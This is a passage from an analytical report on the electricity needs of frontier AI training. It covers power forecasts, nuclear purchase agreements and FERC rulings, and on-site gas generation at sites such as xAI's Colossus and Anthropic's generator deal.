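Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a much larger case, a 10 GW run at 23 sites in the eastern United States joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. Each training step takes about five seconds, so the sites have to exchange their results within a quarter of a second to keep the delay under 5%. The signal takes 24 milliseconds of that to travel through the fiber. Sending the updates for a 72-trillion-parameter model takes nearly all the rest, even with links that have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

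Splitting a training run across linked sites is affordable, but it adds points of failure and requires permits in many places. Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses as large as they can and to link sites only when they cannot get enough power at one. It also concluded that pooling chips over the ordinary internet could work at frontier scale, but that small developers using this method were unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

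### Forecasts of power per run

The most detailed forecast is the one that EPRI and Epoch AI published in August 2025. They expected the largest training runs to need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, measured as facility power. They started from about 100 MW in early 2025 and calculated the growth each year as follows:

Growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

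The projection assumed that training computation would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, as it had since 2018, and that each year chips would do 33–52% more computation per watt and runs would get 10–20% longer. With the middle of each range, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6-fold a year. The projection's full range was 2.2- to 2.9-fold.

The forecast is faster than the historical rate of 2.2, mainly because EPRI and Epoch AI did not think runs could keep getting longer after lengthening by at least 26% a year. If runs stop getting longer, developers have to use more chips at once to keep computation growing as fast. The white paper acknowledges that they could instead accept slower growth. It does not model whether anyone could supply 10 GW to a single run.

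Other Epoch AI projections for 2030 fall within the same range, but they don't independently confirm it because they extend similar trends. Epoch AI projected 9 GW for the largest AI supercomputer by assuming that power would keep doubling every year, and Ostrovsky projects 10 GW for a frontier training run by the end of the decade.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) projected much faster growth, with a single training run needing a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If a handful of American companies did the same, frontier training would need 20–25 GW in total by 2028. Power per run would have to more than triple every year to rise from 100–150 MW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2028. Anthropic made its projection conditional on the United States unlocking the potential of its energy sector, and it would benefit from the faster permits and grid connections that the document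 argues for. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that one frontier model would "soon require gigawatts of power", but did not give a year.

So far, sites have grown about as fast as EPRI and Epoch AI expected training runs to grow. The record for site power has doubled every ten months, which is 2.3-fold a year and near the bottom of their range. Their growth rates imply a largest run of roughly 270 to 380 MW by April 2026, a range that includes the upper bound for GPT-5.5 at Abilene. By early November 2026, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene each had more than 1 GW of operating facility power, under Epoch AI's usual PUE assumptions. A developer with an entire site of that size could begin a gigawatt run more than a year before 2028.

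It is harder to tell whether the training runs themselves have kept pace. If the size of the largest run had grown 4.2-fold a year since Grok 4, it would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026 and would match the gigawatt example around January 2027. No known run is close to either size, so either growth has slowed or developers no longer disclose enough to show that it has continued.

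Anthropic's projected 2 GW training run in 2027 looks difficult for a single campus, and its projected 5 GW run in 2028 looks out of reach for one. In Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, Colossus 2 is due to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, or about 2.1 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. A 2 GW run there would take almost the entire site, which currently has three users. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2.7 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. A 5 GW run that year would need at least two campuses of that size.

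### Four thresholds

The known runs and the forecasts suggest four useful sizes for judging who could power a training run. Each is the facility power available to one run for 90 days, at a single site or linked sites. The other assumptions are the same as in the gigawatt example: GB200 chips, a PUE of 1.3 and 30% utilization at the 8-bit rate.

| Facility power | IT power | GB200 chips | Operations in 90 days | Comparison |
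|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 GW | 77 MW | 37,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ | About the computation of Grok 3 |
| 0.3 GW | 231 MW | 110,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | All of Abilene in April 2026 |
| 1 GW | 769 MW | 370,000 | 4.3 × 10²⁷ | Low end of EPRI's forecast for 2028 |
| 5 GW | 3,846 MW | 1.8 million | 2 × 10²⁸ | Anthropic's projection for 2028 |

The power thresholds stay fixed, but the computation they allow will grow as chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its power has doubled every ten. Computation per watt has therefore grown by about 40% a year. At that rate, a developer with 0.1 GW could train a somewhat larger model every year without securing more electricity, though it would fall further behind a rival whose power was also growing.

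## Contracts with nuclear plants

Nuclear reactors run day and night and emit no carbon dioxide, which suits companies with steady demand and climate targets. Between 2024 and 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google signed contracts with American nuclear plants, mostly for 20 years. But most of the electricity due before 2030 will come from reactors that were already running, and few of the contracts deliver it to a particular data center.

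### What a power purchase agreement buys

Under a power purchase agreement (PPA), a customer buys a plant's output for years on agreed terms. The plant's owner can sell up to three products separately. Energy is the electricity, priced by the megawatt-hour. Capacity is a promise that the plant will be available when the grid is short of power, and PJM buys these promises in advance through auctions. A clean-energy attribute is a certificate that a plant produced one megawatt-hour without carbon emissions, and it lets the buyer describe its electricity use as clean.

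Talen Energy, which owns most of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, sold capacity from Guernsey, a gas plant in Ohio, in November 2026. The buyer will pay about $100 million a year for seven years, according to Talen's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026). The sale covers only capacity, so Talen can still sell Guernsey's electricity to someone else.

A company that buys any of these products still needs a grid connection for its data center. A reactor's electricity flows into the shared network, and a data center draws from its own substation whether or not its owner has a PPA. In many contracts, the money also moves separately from the power. Suppose a company agrees to pay a plant $80 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $50. The plant sells its electricity on the market for $50, and the company pays it another $30. The company's data center buys electricity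 from a local supplier at the market price, so the total cost is $80. If the market price rises to $100, the plant pays the company $20, and the total is still $80. The contract gives both sides a stable price, but it doesn't shorten a data center's wait for a transformer.

Meta's contract with the power company Vistra, signed in January 2026, shows that a nuclear contract may be only loosely linked to a particular data center. It covers two operating plants in Ohio, Perry and Davis-Besse. Meta has said that its nuclear agreements will help power Prometheus, its campus in the same state. But Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, said that the plants would "continue to operate as they do today", with their power flowing to the grid, as World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* reports. Deliveries from Perry were due to begin in December 2026. Prometheus was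 already one of the largest operating AI sites in November, so it was running on electricity from other sources before those deliveries began.

The megawatts in a nuclear contract measure the plant's output, so they are most comparable to a data center's facility power. At a PUE of 1.2, an 835 MW reactor could support just under 700 MW of IT power, ignoring transmission losses.

### Existing plants, restarts, uprates and new reactors

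Whether a PPA adds electricity to the grid depends on whether the plant would have produced that electricity anyway. If the plant would have kept running without the contract, the contract adds no supply, but the data center still adds demand. A restart brings back a closed reactor, and an uprate raises the output of a working one, usually by replacing equipment such as turbines. A new reactor adds the most electricity but takes the longest.

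Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, has mainly sold output from existing capacity. It signed power purchase agreements for about 920 MW in the second quarter of 2026, and roughly 890 MW of that will come from plants as they are now, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026).

Constellation's autumn deals with Google and Amazon included more new supply. Google contracted for 3,590 MW in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026). Uprates at several plants will supply 890 MW of that, starting in 2028. The other 2,700 MW has no specific source, and Google described it as revenue certainty for Constellation's operating plants. A week earlier, Amazon had contracted for 690 MW from Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. Of that, 190 MW will come from an uprate there between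 2030 and 2032, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* (Walton, 2026) puts the expansions under the two deals at almost 1.1 GW, about a quarter of the 4,280 MW the companies bought.

Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, argues that existing plants have to power the early phase of the AI build-out, because otherwise every data center would wait for a new power plant. He is right about the timing, because a large reactor takes longer to build than a gigawatt campus. But Constellation profits from selling power from the plants it already has, and he doesn't account for the homes and factories that relied on the same reactors. They still need power, and the region has to find more of it on the hottest afternoons.

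In November 2026 Constellation was pursuing contracts that partly address this objection. They combine nuclear output with batteries, additional generation and demand response, in which customers agree to use less electricity at busy times (Martucci, 2026, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*).

The case for buying existing output is stronger when a plant might otherwise close. The licenses for the two reactors at Calvert Cliffs expire in 2034 and 2036, and Constellation says Amazon's commitment will help it seek 20-year extensions. If the plant would have shut without the contract, Amazon will have preserved 1,790 MW, more than nine times what the uprate adds. But that benefit doesn't start until the mid-2030s, and with demand rising this fast, Constellation might well have found another buyer.

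Raising an existing plant's output (an uprate) is quicker than building a new plant, but the larger output may still need a larger grid connection. In the spring of 2026, Constellation applied to add 5 GW of capacity in PJM, including some uprates. In its first such round in four years, PJM had received 811 applications totaling 220 GW, according to Nuclear News' *FERC decision on Crane restart coming in June or July* (2026).

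### Microsoft and Three Mile Island

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of Three Mile Island unit 1, a reactor of about 835 MW in Pennsylvania, for 20 years. Constellation had closed the reactor in 2019 because cheap gas had made it unprofitable. Unit 2 had shut permanently after a partial meltdown in 1979. Constellation renamed unit 1 the Crane Clean Energy Center and planned to restart it by 2028, then moved the target up to 2027.

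Microsoft's stated purpose was to match the electricity its data centers use across the PJM region with carbon-free energy. Matching is based on totals over time. Constellation's reactors ran at 93% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate Crane would produce 6.8 TWh a year. Data centers use 60–80% of their capacity on average, so Crane could match the consumption of sites with 1.0 to 1.3 GW of facility power. When those sites needed full power, Crane would supply only 835 MW, and the grid would have to supply the rest.

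The contract also doesn't directly supply power to Microsoft's largest AI sites, the two Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Georgia, because both are outside PJM's territory.

In March 2026, Reuters reported on a PJM analysis suggesting that Crane might not connect until 2031. Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026) reports that Dominguez insisted the plant would start in 2027. The two dates refer to different things. PJM had approved a connection from 2027, but it had also found that the upgrades needed to deliver all of Crane's power safely might not be finished until after 2030. Until then, Crane could run, but it might not reach full output or earn full credit in the capacity market. Dominguez told investors in May that the dispute was about that credit, not the restart date.

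Constellation sought to move grid rights to Crane from another of its plants. These capacity interconnection rights let a generator count as capacity, up to a set number of megawatts, because PJM has established that the network can deliver its power when demand is high. Eddystone, a gas and oil plant near Philadelphia, has two 380 MW units that Constellation had planned to close in 2025, but the Department of Energy had ordered them to stay open. Constellation argued that it could comply with the order without the units' capacity rights, by selling only energy from them, and asked FERC for a waiver that would free the rights for Crane.

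FERC approved the waiver on June 1, 2026. It found that transferring the 760 MW of rights could "potentially" let Crane operate fully before the end of 2030, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The restart never depended on the waiver, according to Nuclear News' *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart* (2026). But a refusal could have limited how much power Crane delivered once it was running.

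In late September 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, completed its environmental review and found no significant impact. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that Constellation's requests for one exemption and three license amendments were still pending. Approval would let Crane run until April 2034, when its old license was due to expire. The 20-year contract would outlast that license, so Constellation also plans to seek an extension to 2054. A $1 billion federal loan covers part of the cost. Constellation described the work as ahead of schedule, and in August Dominguez had said the restart would come in the second half of 2027.

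Crane does well on three of the five tests of secured power, because the amount, supplier and starting date are all clear. The permits were well advanced but incomplete in September. The contract is weakest on place. Crane will add 835 MW to a grid that needs it, but the contract assigns the power to the whole PJM region and not to a site, so Microsoft cannot count it toward a training run at any one campus.

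### Amazon and Susquehanna

In March 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside Talen's Susquehanna plant for $650 million, with a contract for up to 960 MW. It planned to take the electricity straight from the plant, behind the meter, to avoid the wait for grid upgrades and the charges for using transmission lines.

Susquehanna's interconnection agreement, which sets the terms on which the plant connects to the grid, already allowed 300 MW for a data center beside it. In 2024 Talen's Cole Muller told investors that the parties had to amend the agreement to exceed that amount, according to S&P Global. In June of that year, PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW.

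Two large utility owners, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected that a data center beside a reactor still benefits from the grid, because the reactor cannot run without a stable network around it. If the campus paid no transmission charges, other customers might have to cover as much as $140 million a year. The companies also worried about losing a large plant's output to a single customer while demand was rising.

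Talen replied that the campus would not draw power from the grid and so should not pay for it. If the reactors stopped, protective equipment would disconnect the campus so that it could not draw hundreds of megawatts from the grid. PJM had studied the change and considered the special terms necessary to keep the grid reliable.

FERC voted two to one in November 2024 to reject the amendment on narrow grounds. PJM has a standard interconnection agreement, and anyone who wants different terms must prove that the particular case requires them. The majority found that PJM had not done so. Commissioner Mark Christie added that such arrangements raised wider questions about reliability and consumers' bills, which the commission should examine first. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented, arguing that the decision set back reliability and American leadership in AI. In April 2025, FERC refused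 to change its ruling.

FERC's refusals blocked an additional 180 MW and did not affect the existing 300 MW. But Amazon had planned for 960 MW, and it could not get most of that power behind the meter without FERC's approval.

In June 2025 Talen and Amazon replaced the arrangement with a larger contract that runs to 2042. Talen will sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW, reaching the full amount by 2032. That is about 87% of the 2.2 GW of nuclear capacity that Talen owned in mid-2026, according to Talen Energy's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The power is now delivered in front of the meter, which means that PPL Electric Utilities, the local utility, carries it over the public grid and Amazon pays the usual transmission charges. Amazon can also take some of the power at other sites in Pennsylvania. When a reactor stops for refueling, the grid can supply the campus.

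S&P Global reports that Talen's chief executive, Mark McFarland, later described this as pivoting to "a better commercial solution". He had reason to, since the contract doubled the original volume. Amazon gave up its exemption from transmission charges and got a more dependable supply, but the campus now relies on PPL's lines and substations as it grows.

Talen told investors in late 2025 that the campus "has been electrified", according to Statementdog's call transcript, *Talen Energy Corp (TLN) 2025 Q3*. The campus was still drawing power behind the meter, so its direct supply could not have exceeded 300 MW. Talen expected to finish switching to grid delivery in spring 2026, after work on the transmission lines, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. The contract therefore supports counting 1,920 MW as contracted by 2032, but only a much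 smaller amount as operating in 2026.

This is the strongest of the large nuclear deals on the five tests. It specifies an amount, a supplier, a final date and a campus where construction is under way, and the reactors already have licenses. The main uncertainty is how quickly Amazon and PPL can add buildings and grid equipment. However, the contract adds no generation. Susquehanna was already supplying the region, so other plants will have to replace whatever power Amazon takes.

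### FERC's rules for data centers beside power plants

The Susquehanna case settled one agreement but left other developers without clear rules. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules were unjust and unreasonable because they did not set out how a data center beside a power plant could get grid service or what it should pay.

FERC told PJM to offer alternatives to full service. One lets a data center reserve a fixed amount of grid power smaller than its total demand. If a 1,000 MW site reserves 200 MW, PJM has to plan the network for only 200 MW, which may need fewer upgrades. The other 800 MW must come from the plant next door, and if the plant fails, the site has to cut its demand to 200 MW within moments. Another option is interruptible service while the site waits for upgrades, which lets PJM cut off supply when the network is short.

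These options suit inference better than training, because inference can move to another data center during an interruption. A training run would have to stop and resume from its last saved state, which wastes time on hundreds of thousands of chips. Batteries or on-site generators could cover short gaps, at extra cost.

Exelon and American Electric Power won part of their argument, because the order makes data centers beside power plants pay for the grid service they use. The order also benefits developers, who no longer have to negotiate special terms for each site. It applies only to PJM, and it did not restore the original Susquehanna plan.

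### The other nuclear agreements

The table lists each contract's plant output and the terms known by November 2026. "Up to" marks amounts that depend on options or on later decisions to build.

| Buyer and plant | Signed | Plant output | Start | New supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Clinton (Illinois) | June 2025 | 1,121 MW | June 2027 | No, except a 30 MW uprate |
| Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse (Ohio) | January 2026 | 2,176 MW | December 2026 and December 2027 | No |
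| Meta, uprates at Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley (Pennsylvania) | January 2026 | About 430 MW | 2031 to 2034 | Yes, uprates |
| Meta, Oklo (Ohio) | January 2026 | Up to 1,200 MW | 2030 at the earliest, full output by 2034 | Yes, new reactors |
| Meta, TerraPower | January 2026 | Up to 690 MW from the first two reactors | 2032 at the earliest | Yes, new reactors |
| Google, Duane Arnold (Iowa) | October 2025 | 615 MW, part of it for a local cooperative | Early 2029 | Yes, restart |
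| Google, Constellation uprates | October 2026 | 890 MW | From 2028 | Yes, uprates |
| Google, Kairos Power | October 2024 | 50 MW from the first plant, up to 500 MW by 2035 | 2030 | Yes, new reactors |
| Amazon, Comanche Peak (Texas) | September 2025 | 1,200 MW | Late 2027, full amount by 2032 | No |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs (Maryland) | September 2026 | 690 MW | Uprate from 2030 to 2032 | 190 MW is an uprate |
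| Amazon, X-energy (Washington State) | October 2024 | 320 MW at first, up to 960 MW | Early 2030s | Yes, new reactors |

If every project keeps to its schedule, these deals will add almost no new nuclear supply by the end of 2028 beyond Crane and the first of Google's uprates. EPRI expects the largest training runs to need 1–2 GW that year.

Meta's contracts for existing nuclear plants fix the amount of power, the date and the supplier, and the reactors are running under current licenses. The contracts do not tie delivery to a data center. The Clinton contract is the most likely to have preserved supply, because it begins when a state subsidy that had helped keep the plant open expires.

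The Comanche Peak contract is more clearly tied to a particular facility. Burke said that Amazon would build one to use the 1,200 MW, with first power in 2027. The reactors are ready, so the timing depends on Amazon's construction and the connection. Even with an existing plant, a contract can be signed years before the power is delivered. McFarland said in February 2026 that it was "almost irrelevant" whether a customer signed for 1 GW that year, since the power would not start flowing until 2028.

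Duane Arnold closed in 2020, and its owner, NextEra Energy, has to repair and relicense it. Duane Arnold, Crane and Michigan's Palisades are the three closed plants that American companies are trying to restart. The Associated Press's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls the effort unprecedented, which is a reason for caution about all three restart dates. A restart has a large advantage over a new plant because the reactor, the site and many of the transmission lines already exist.

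The agreements for new reactors are much weaker. Oklo, TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy had never operated a commercial reactor when they signed, and each has to license and build a new design. Meta's rights to six more TerraPower reactors, with 2.1 GW due by 2035, are closer to an option than a supply contract. Amazon and X-energy's wider goal of more than 5 GW by 2039 is only announced capacity.

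Google's first Kairos plant, in Tennessee, is more definite but small, at 50 MW. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, agreed to buy the electricity for its grid, while Google receives the clean-energy attributes for its data centers in the region.

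## Gas generation at the data center

The nuclear contracts will add little new electricity before 2029, and a data center that buys a reactor's output usually still needs a grid connection. A gas plant on the site avoids the wait for that connection. Its owner needs generators, a gas supply and an air permit, but not a new utility line. Some of these plants will power their data centers indefinitely. Others provide bridge power, supplying the site until the grid connection is ready and then becoming its backup. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes bridge power as one of the most popular approaches.

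### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A simple-cycle gas turbine works like a jet engine, and some models are converted jet engines. It compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust past blades that turn a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the heat left in the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine. This makes the plant 50–80% more efficient than a simple-cycle turbine.

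A reciprocating engine burns gas in cylinders, as a car engine does. A fuel cell produces electricity without burning the gas, by combining hydrogen from it with oxygen across a ceramic layer. This also produces water and carbon dioxide, but very little of the pollution that causes smog.

Pandey and colleagues gave these sizes, waiting times and costs in December 2025. Efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity, follows from their other figures.

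| Equipment | Output per unit | Efficiency | Wait | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 5–60 MW | About 33–40% | 12–36 months | $1,500–2,000 |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | Better than a turbine at 50–80% of full output | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | About 49–57% | A few weeks to install after delivery | $3,000–4,000 |

Large combined-cycle plants are more efficient than any of these, at more than 60%, but they take the longest to bring online. A turbine core weighs 300 to 500 tons, and a plant takes 24 to 30 months to build and test once permitted. By September 2026 the first free factory slots for turbines were after 2030, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). AI companies have therefore turned to engines, which utilities are less interested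 in buying.

The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an environmental group, argues that developers who burn gas should at least have to use modern, efficient equipment such as combined-cycle turbines. But a developer who wants power in 2027 can rarely get a large combined-cycle plant in time.

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an off-grid site costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for the data center and its computers. They calculate that a developer could earn back the $5 billion in 20 days, assuming customers pay it $100 billion a year per gigawatt to use its models. In December 2025 their firm, SemiAnalysis, had estimated that a cloud company earns $10–12 billion a year from a gigawatt. At that rate, the payback would take five to six months. Either way, waiting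 several years for a cheaper grid connection makes little financial sense.

### Why installed megawatts exceed usable ones

Generators break down and need maintenance, so an off-grid site has to install spares. The US grid can draw on many other generators when one stops. Over ten years it was available 99.93% of the time on average, with about six hours of outages a year.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of a data center with 200 MW of facility power and turbines of 30 MW each:

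- Running: 7 turbines at about 95% of full output = 200 MW
- Ready to start if one fails: 1 turbine
- In reserve, so that another can go in for maintenance: 1 turbine
- Installed capacity: 9 × 30 MW = 270 MW
- Usable share: 200 MW ÷ 270 MW = 74%

At a PUE of 1.4, the 200 MW would support 143 MW of IT power, so the installed capacity is nearly twice the IT power. Hot weather also lowers a turbine's output, so the same site in the American Southwest might need ten or eleven turbines.

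Socrates South, a plant that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio, has an even lower usable share, with 306 MW of generators to deliver 200 MW. The plant combines three turbine models with a set of small engines, which Pandey and colleagues take as a sign that Williams cared more about speed than easy maintenance.

Sites with larger generating units need more backup capacity. A site that runs on a single 400 MW turbine needs another source of 400 MW when the turbine stops. Training clusters can manage with less backup because a run can resume from its last saved state. xAI in Memphis and Crusoe in Abilene both relied on this to avoid building extra generators for their first phases.

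### Batteries and fast swings in load

Spare turbines take minutes to start, but a training run's power demand can change in a fraction of a second because the chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes loads that move between full power and nearly idle that quickly.

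At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. On a public grid, many heavy spinning generators help absorb such swings, but an off-grid site has only its own. Swings like these wear out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla's Megapack batteries. The batteries charge when the chips pause and discharge when the chips resume, which keeps the load on the turbines steadier.

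A steady load also limits pollution. The low-emission burners in modern turbines work properly only above about half of full output. Below that, emissions of carbon monoxide and smog-forming nitrogen oxides rise sharply.

Batteries cannot replace a broken generator for long, because they typically store only two to four hours of power. They also supply much less current than a spinning generator during a short circuit, so ordinary circuit breakers may not detect the fault at a site with no other power source. Most large projects therefore use both batteries and generators. Liberty Energy, which supplies on-site power, said in July 2026 that its data center customers had on average half as much battery capacity as gas capacity. Jeff Ferguson, president of the developer Titus, told Grist that he had bought engines instead of turbines because engines cope better with rapid changes.

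In October 2026, Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported that some developers lacked the expertise to maintain their gas plants and were calling power companies for help with broken turbines.

### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

xAI, now SpaceXAI, showed in 2024 that a large AI site could start without waiting for the grid. For Colossus 1, in Memphis, it rented 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which avoided the wait for new ones. It also brought in 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid, a company that sells power from equipment it installs at the customer's site.

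In November 2024 the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the Memphis utility, approved 150 MW of grid power for Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 278 MW of operating IT power by February 2025, which implies at least 330 MW of facility power. The full 150 MW would have covered less than half of that, so gas had to supply the rest. Colossus 1 has since followed the bridge-power route, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

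Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. Its power plant is across the border in Southaven, on a former Duke Energy site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. xAI could therefore apply for the plant's air permit from Mississippi instead of Shelby County, Tennessee, which had handled the permit for Colossus 1.

*Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, an analysis by the market research firm Cleanview, gives the most recent count of xAI's turbines. The earlier figures come from environmental lawyers, regulators, and Pandey and colleagues.

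| Date | Site | Turbines | Capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Colossus 1 | 35 | About 420 MW | Count by the Southern Environmental Law Center |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 15 | 247 MW | Shelby County air permit |
| December 2025 | Both | Not stated | Over 500 MW | Pandey and colleagues |
| March 2026 | Southaven | 41 | 1,200 MW | Mississippi permit for a permanent plant |
| April 2026 | Southaven | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | Lawsuit by the NAACP |
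| June 2026 | Both | Nearly 60 | 1,500 MW | Cleanview's satellite images |

The permits show what xAI is allowed to run, and the other rows show what observers found on site. The 15 permitted turbines at Colossus 1 cannot account for all of the rise between April and June. Either xAI added several hundred megawatts that spring, or the lawsuit's minimum figures were far too low.

Colossus 2 may also need more power than the approved plant can supply. Epoch AI's late November estimate of 1,246 MW of operating IT power implies about 1.5 GW of facility power, even at a PUE of 1.2. The Southaven permit covers 1.2 GW, with no allowance for spares. The site must have another source of power unless Epoch AI's estimate is too high, which is possible given its margin of error. xAI has ordered 1.9 GW of large turbines from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility, but those count only as equipment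 until they have a site and permits.

### The dispute over air permits

Under the Clean Air Act, the permit a plant needs depends on how much it would emit if it ran at full output all year. A simple-cycle plant that could emit 250 tons of any one pollutant a year normally needs a full review, which requires the owner to model the effect on local air, install the best available controls and allow time for public comment. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a gas plant with good pollution controls would reach 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt campus will usually exceed the threshold.

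Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) notes that xAI has run some of its turbines without permits since 2024. In the main lawsuit, filed in April 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and its Mississippi conference accuse xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech of installing turbines in Southaven without permits between August and December 2025. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports the NAACP's estimate that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a full review. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged amount as more than 5,000 tons. The court has not ruled on either figure.

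The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and to fine the companies up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Two environmental law groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represent the NAACP.

xAI's defense is that it did what the state told it. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator informed the company that the turbines would need no permit. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. In March 2026 the state's Permit Board unanimously approved the permanent plant.

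The Justice Department also tried to have the suit dismissed, asking to join as a plaintiff and arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*. The court refused on October 19, 2026. xAI separately asked a federal appeals court to pause the suit and told the judges that the US military relies on its Grok model for targeting, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

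On October 30, Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She accepted that the regulator had given the company fair notice of its position, but held that the court did not have to follow that position. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen lawsuits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. The case can proceed, but the judge has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

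The state's advice gives xAI a reasonable argument against heavy penalties. xAI's claim that the turbines were temporary is weaker. A short-term exemption makes sense for a generator that leaves when a job is finished, but xAI later sought approval for a permanent plant on the same site. Federal rules are also stricter for turbines than for engines. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the federal exemption for portable equipment covers only reciprocating engines, because all but very small turbines fall under a separate emission standard, as the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026.

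Colossus 2 is already operating, but the lawsuit could still make its power more expensive or restrict how xAI produces it, so the site does not fully pass the permit test for secured power.

### Anthropic's 1.7 GW of generators

Anthropic has secured gas generators before naming a place to use them. In late September 2026, it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR Solutions, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas. The Financial Times reported the deal on November 8, citing one person with knowledge of it, and described it as the largest known purchase of power equipment by an AI company (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*).

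OnePWR had placed the orders about two years earlier but needed money to complete them. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, then took over the orders and the installation. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to wait for Caterpillar to fit a large new order into its production schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*.

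The price works out to $2,000 per kilowatt, at the top of the range that Pandey and colleagues gave for engines. That looks reasonable for a place near the front of the queue. In one resale of a turbine order, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included.

The 1.7 GW is installed capacity. In Pandey and colleagues' engine example, 286 MW of installed capacity serves a 200 MW load, a usable share of 70%. If Anthropic kept the same proportion of spares, its generators could support about 1.2 GW of facility power, or 850 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4.

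Of the five tests of secured power, only the amount is clear. The public does not know where Anthropic will use the generators. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reports that they should become available within two years, but that is not the date a data center will first have power. Caterpillar has to supply machines, not electricity. Anthropic needs a site before it can get an air permit or arrange firm gas deliveries, since a firm pipeline contract names the point of delivery.

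When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it said it expected data centers to compete for gas and pipeline capacity in places that allow on-site generation. It also warned that transformers and other electrical equipment could take years to obtain. Owning the generators removes one of the longest waits, but it only partly secures the 1.7 GW of power.

It would also be a mistake to add the 1.7 GW to Anthropic's other on-site gas, because some of the Caterpillar generators may be meant for the same data centers and would then be counted twice. *How AI is powered* (2026), by Better Data Center Project, a research group critical of the gas build-out, estimates that on-site gas will supply about 2.5 GW of the power Anthropic has contracted.

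### From 177 GW of plans to 5 GW in operation

The practice has spread well beyond xAI. In early 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* identified 46 data centers whose developers planned to generate their own power. Together they had 56 GW of capacity, about 30% of all planned US data center capacity. By October, Earthjustice's *The AI Gas Rush* (2026), written with the Better Data Center Project, counted 177 GW of planned gas generation, equal to 23% of peak US electricity demand in 2025.

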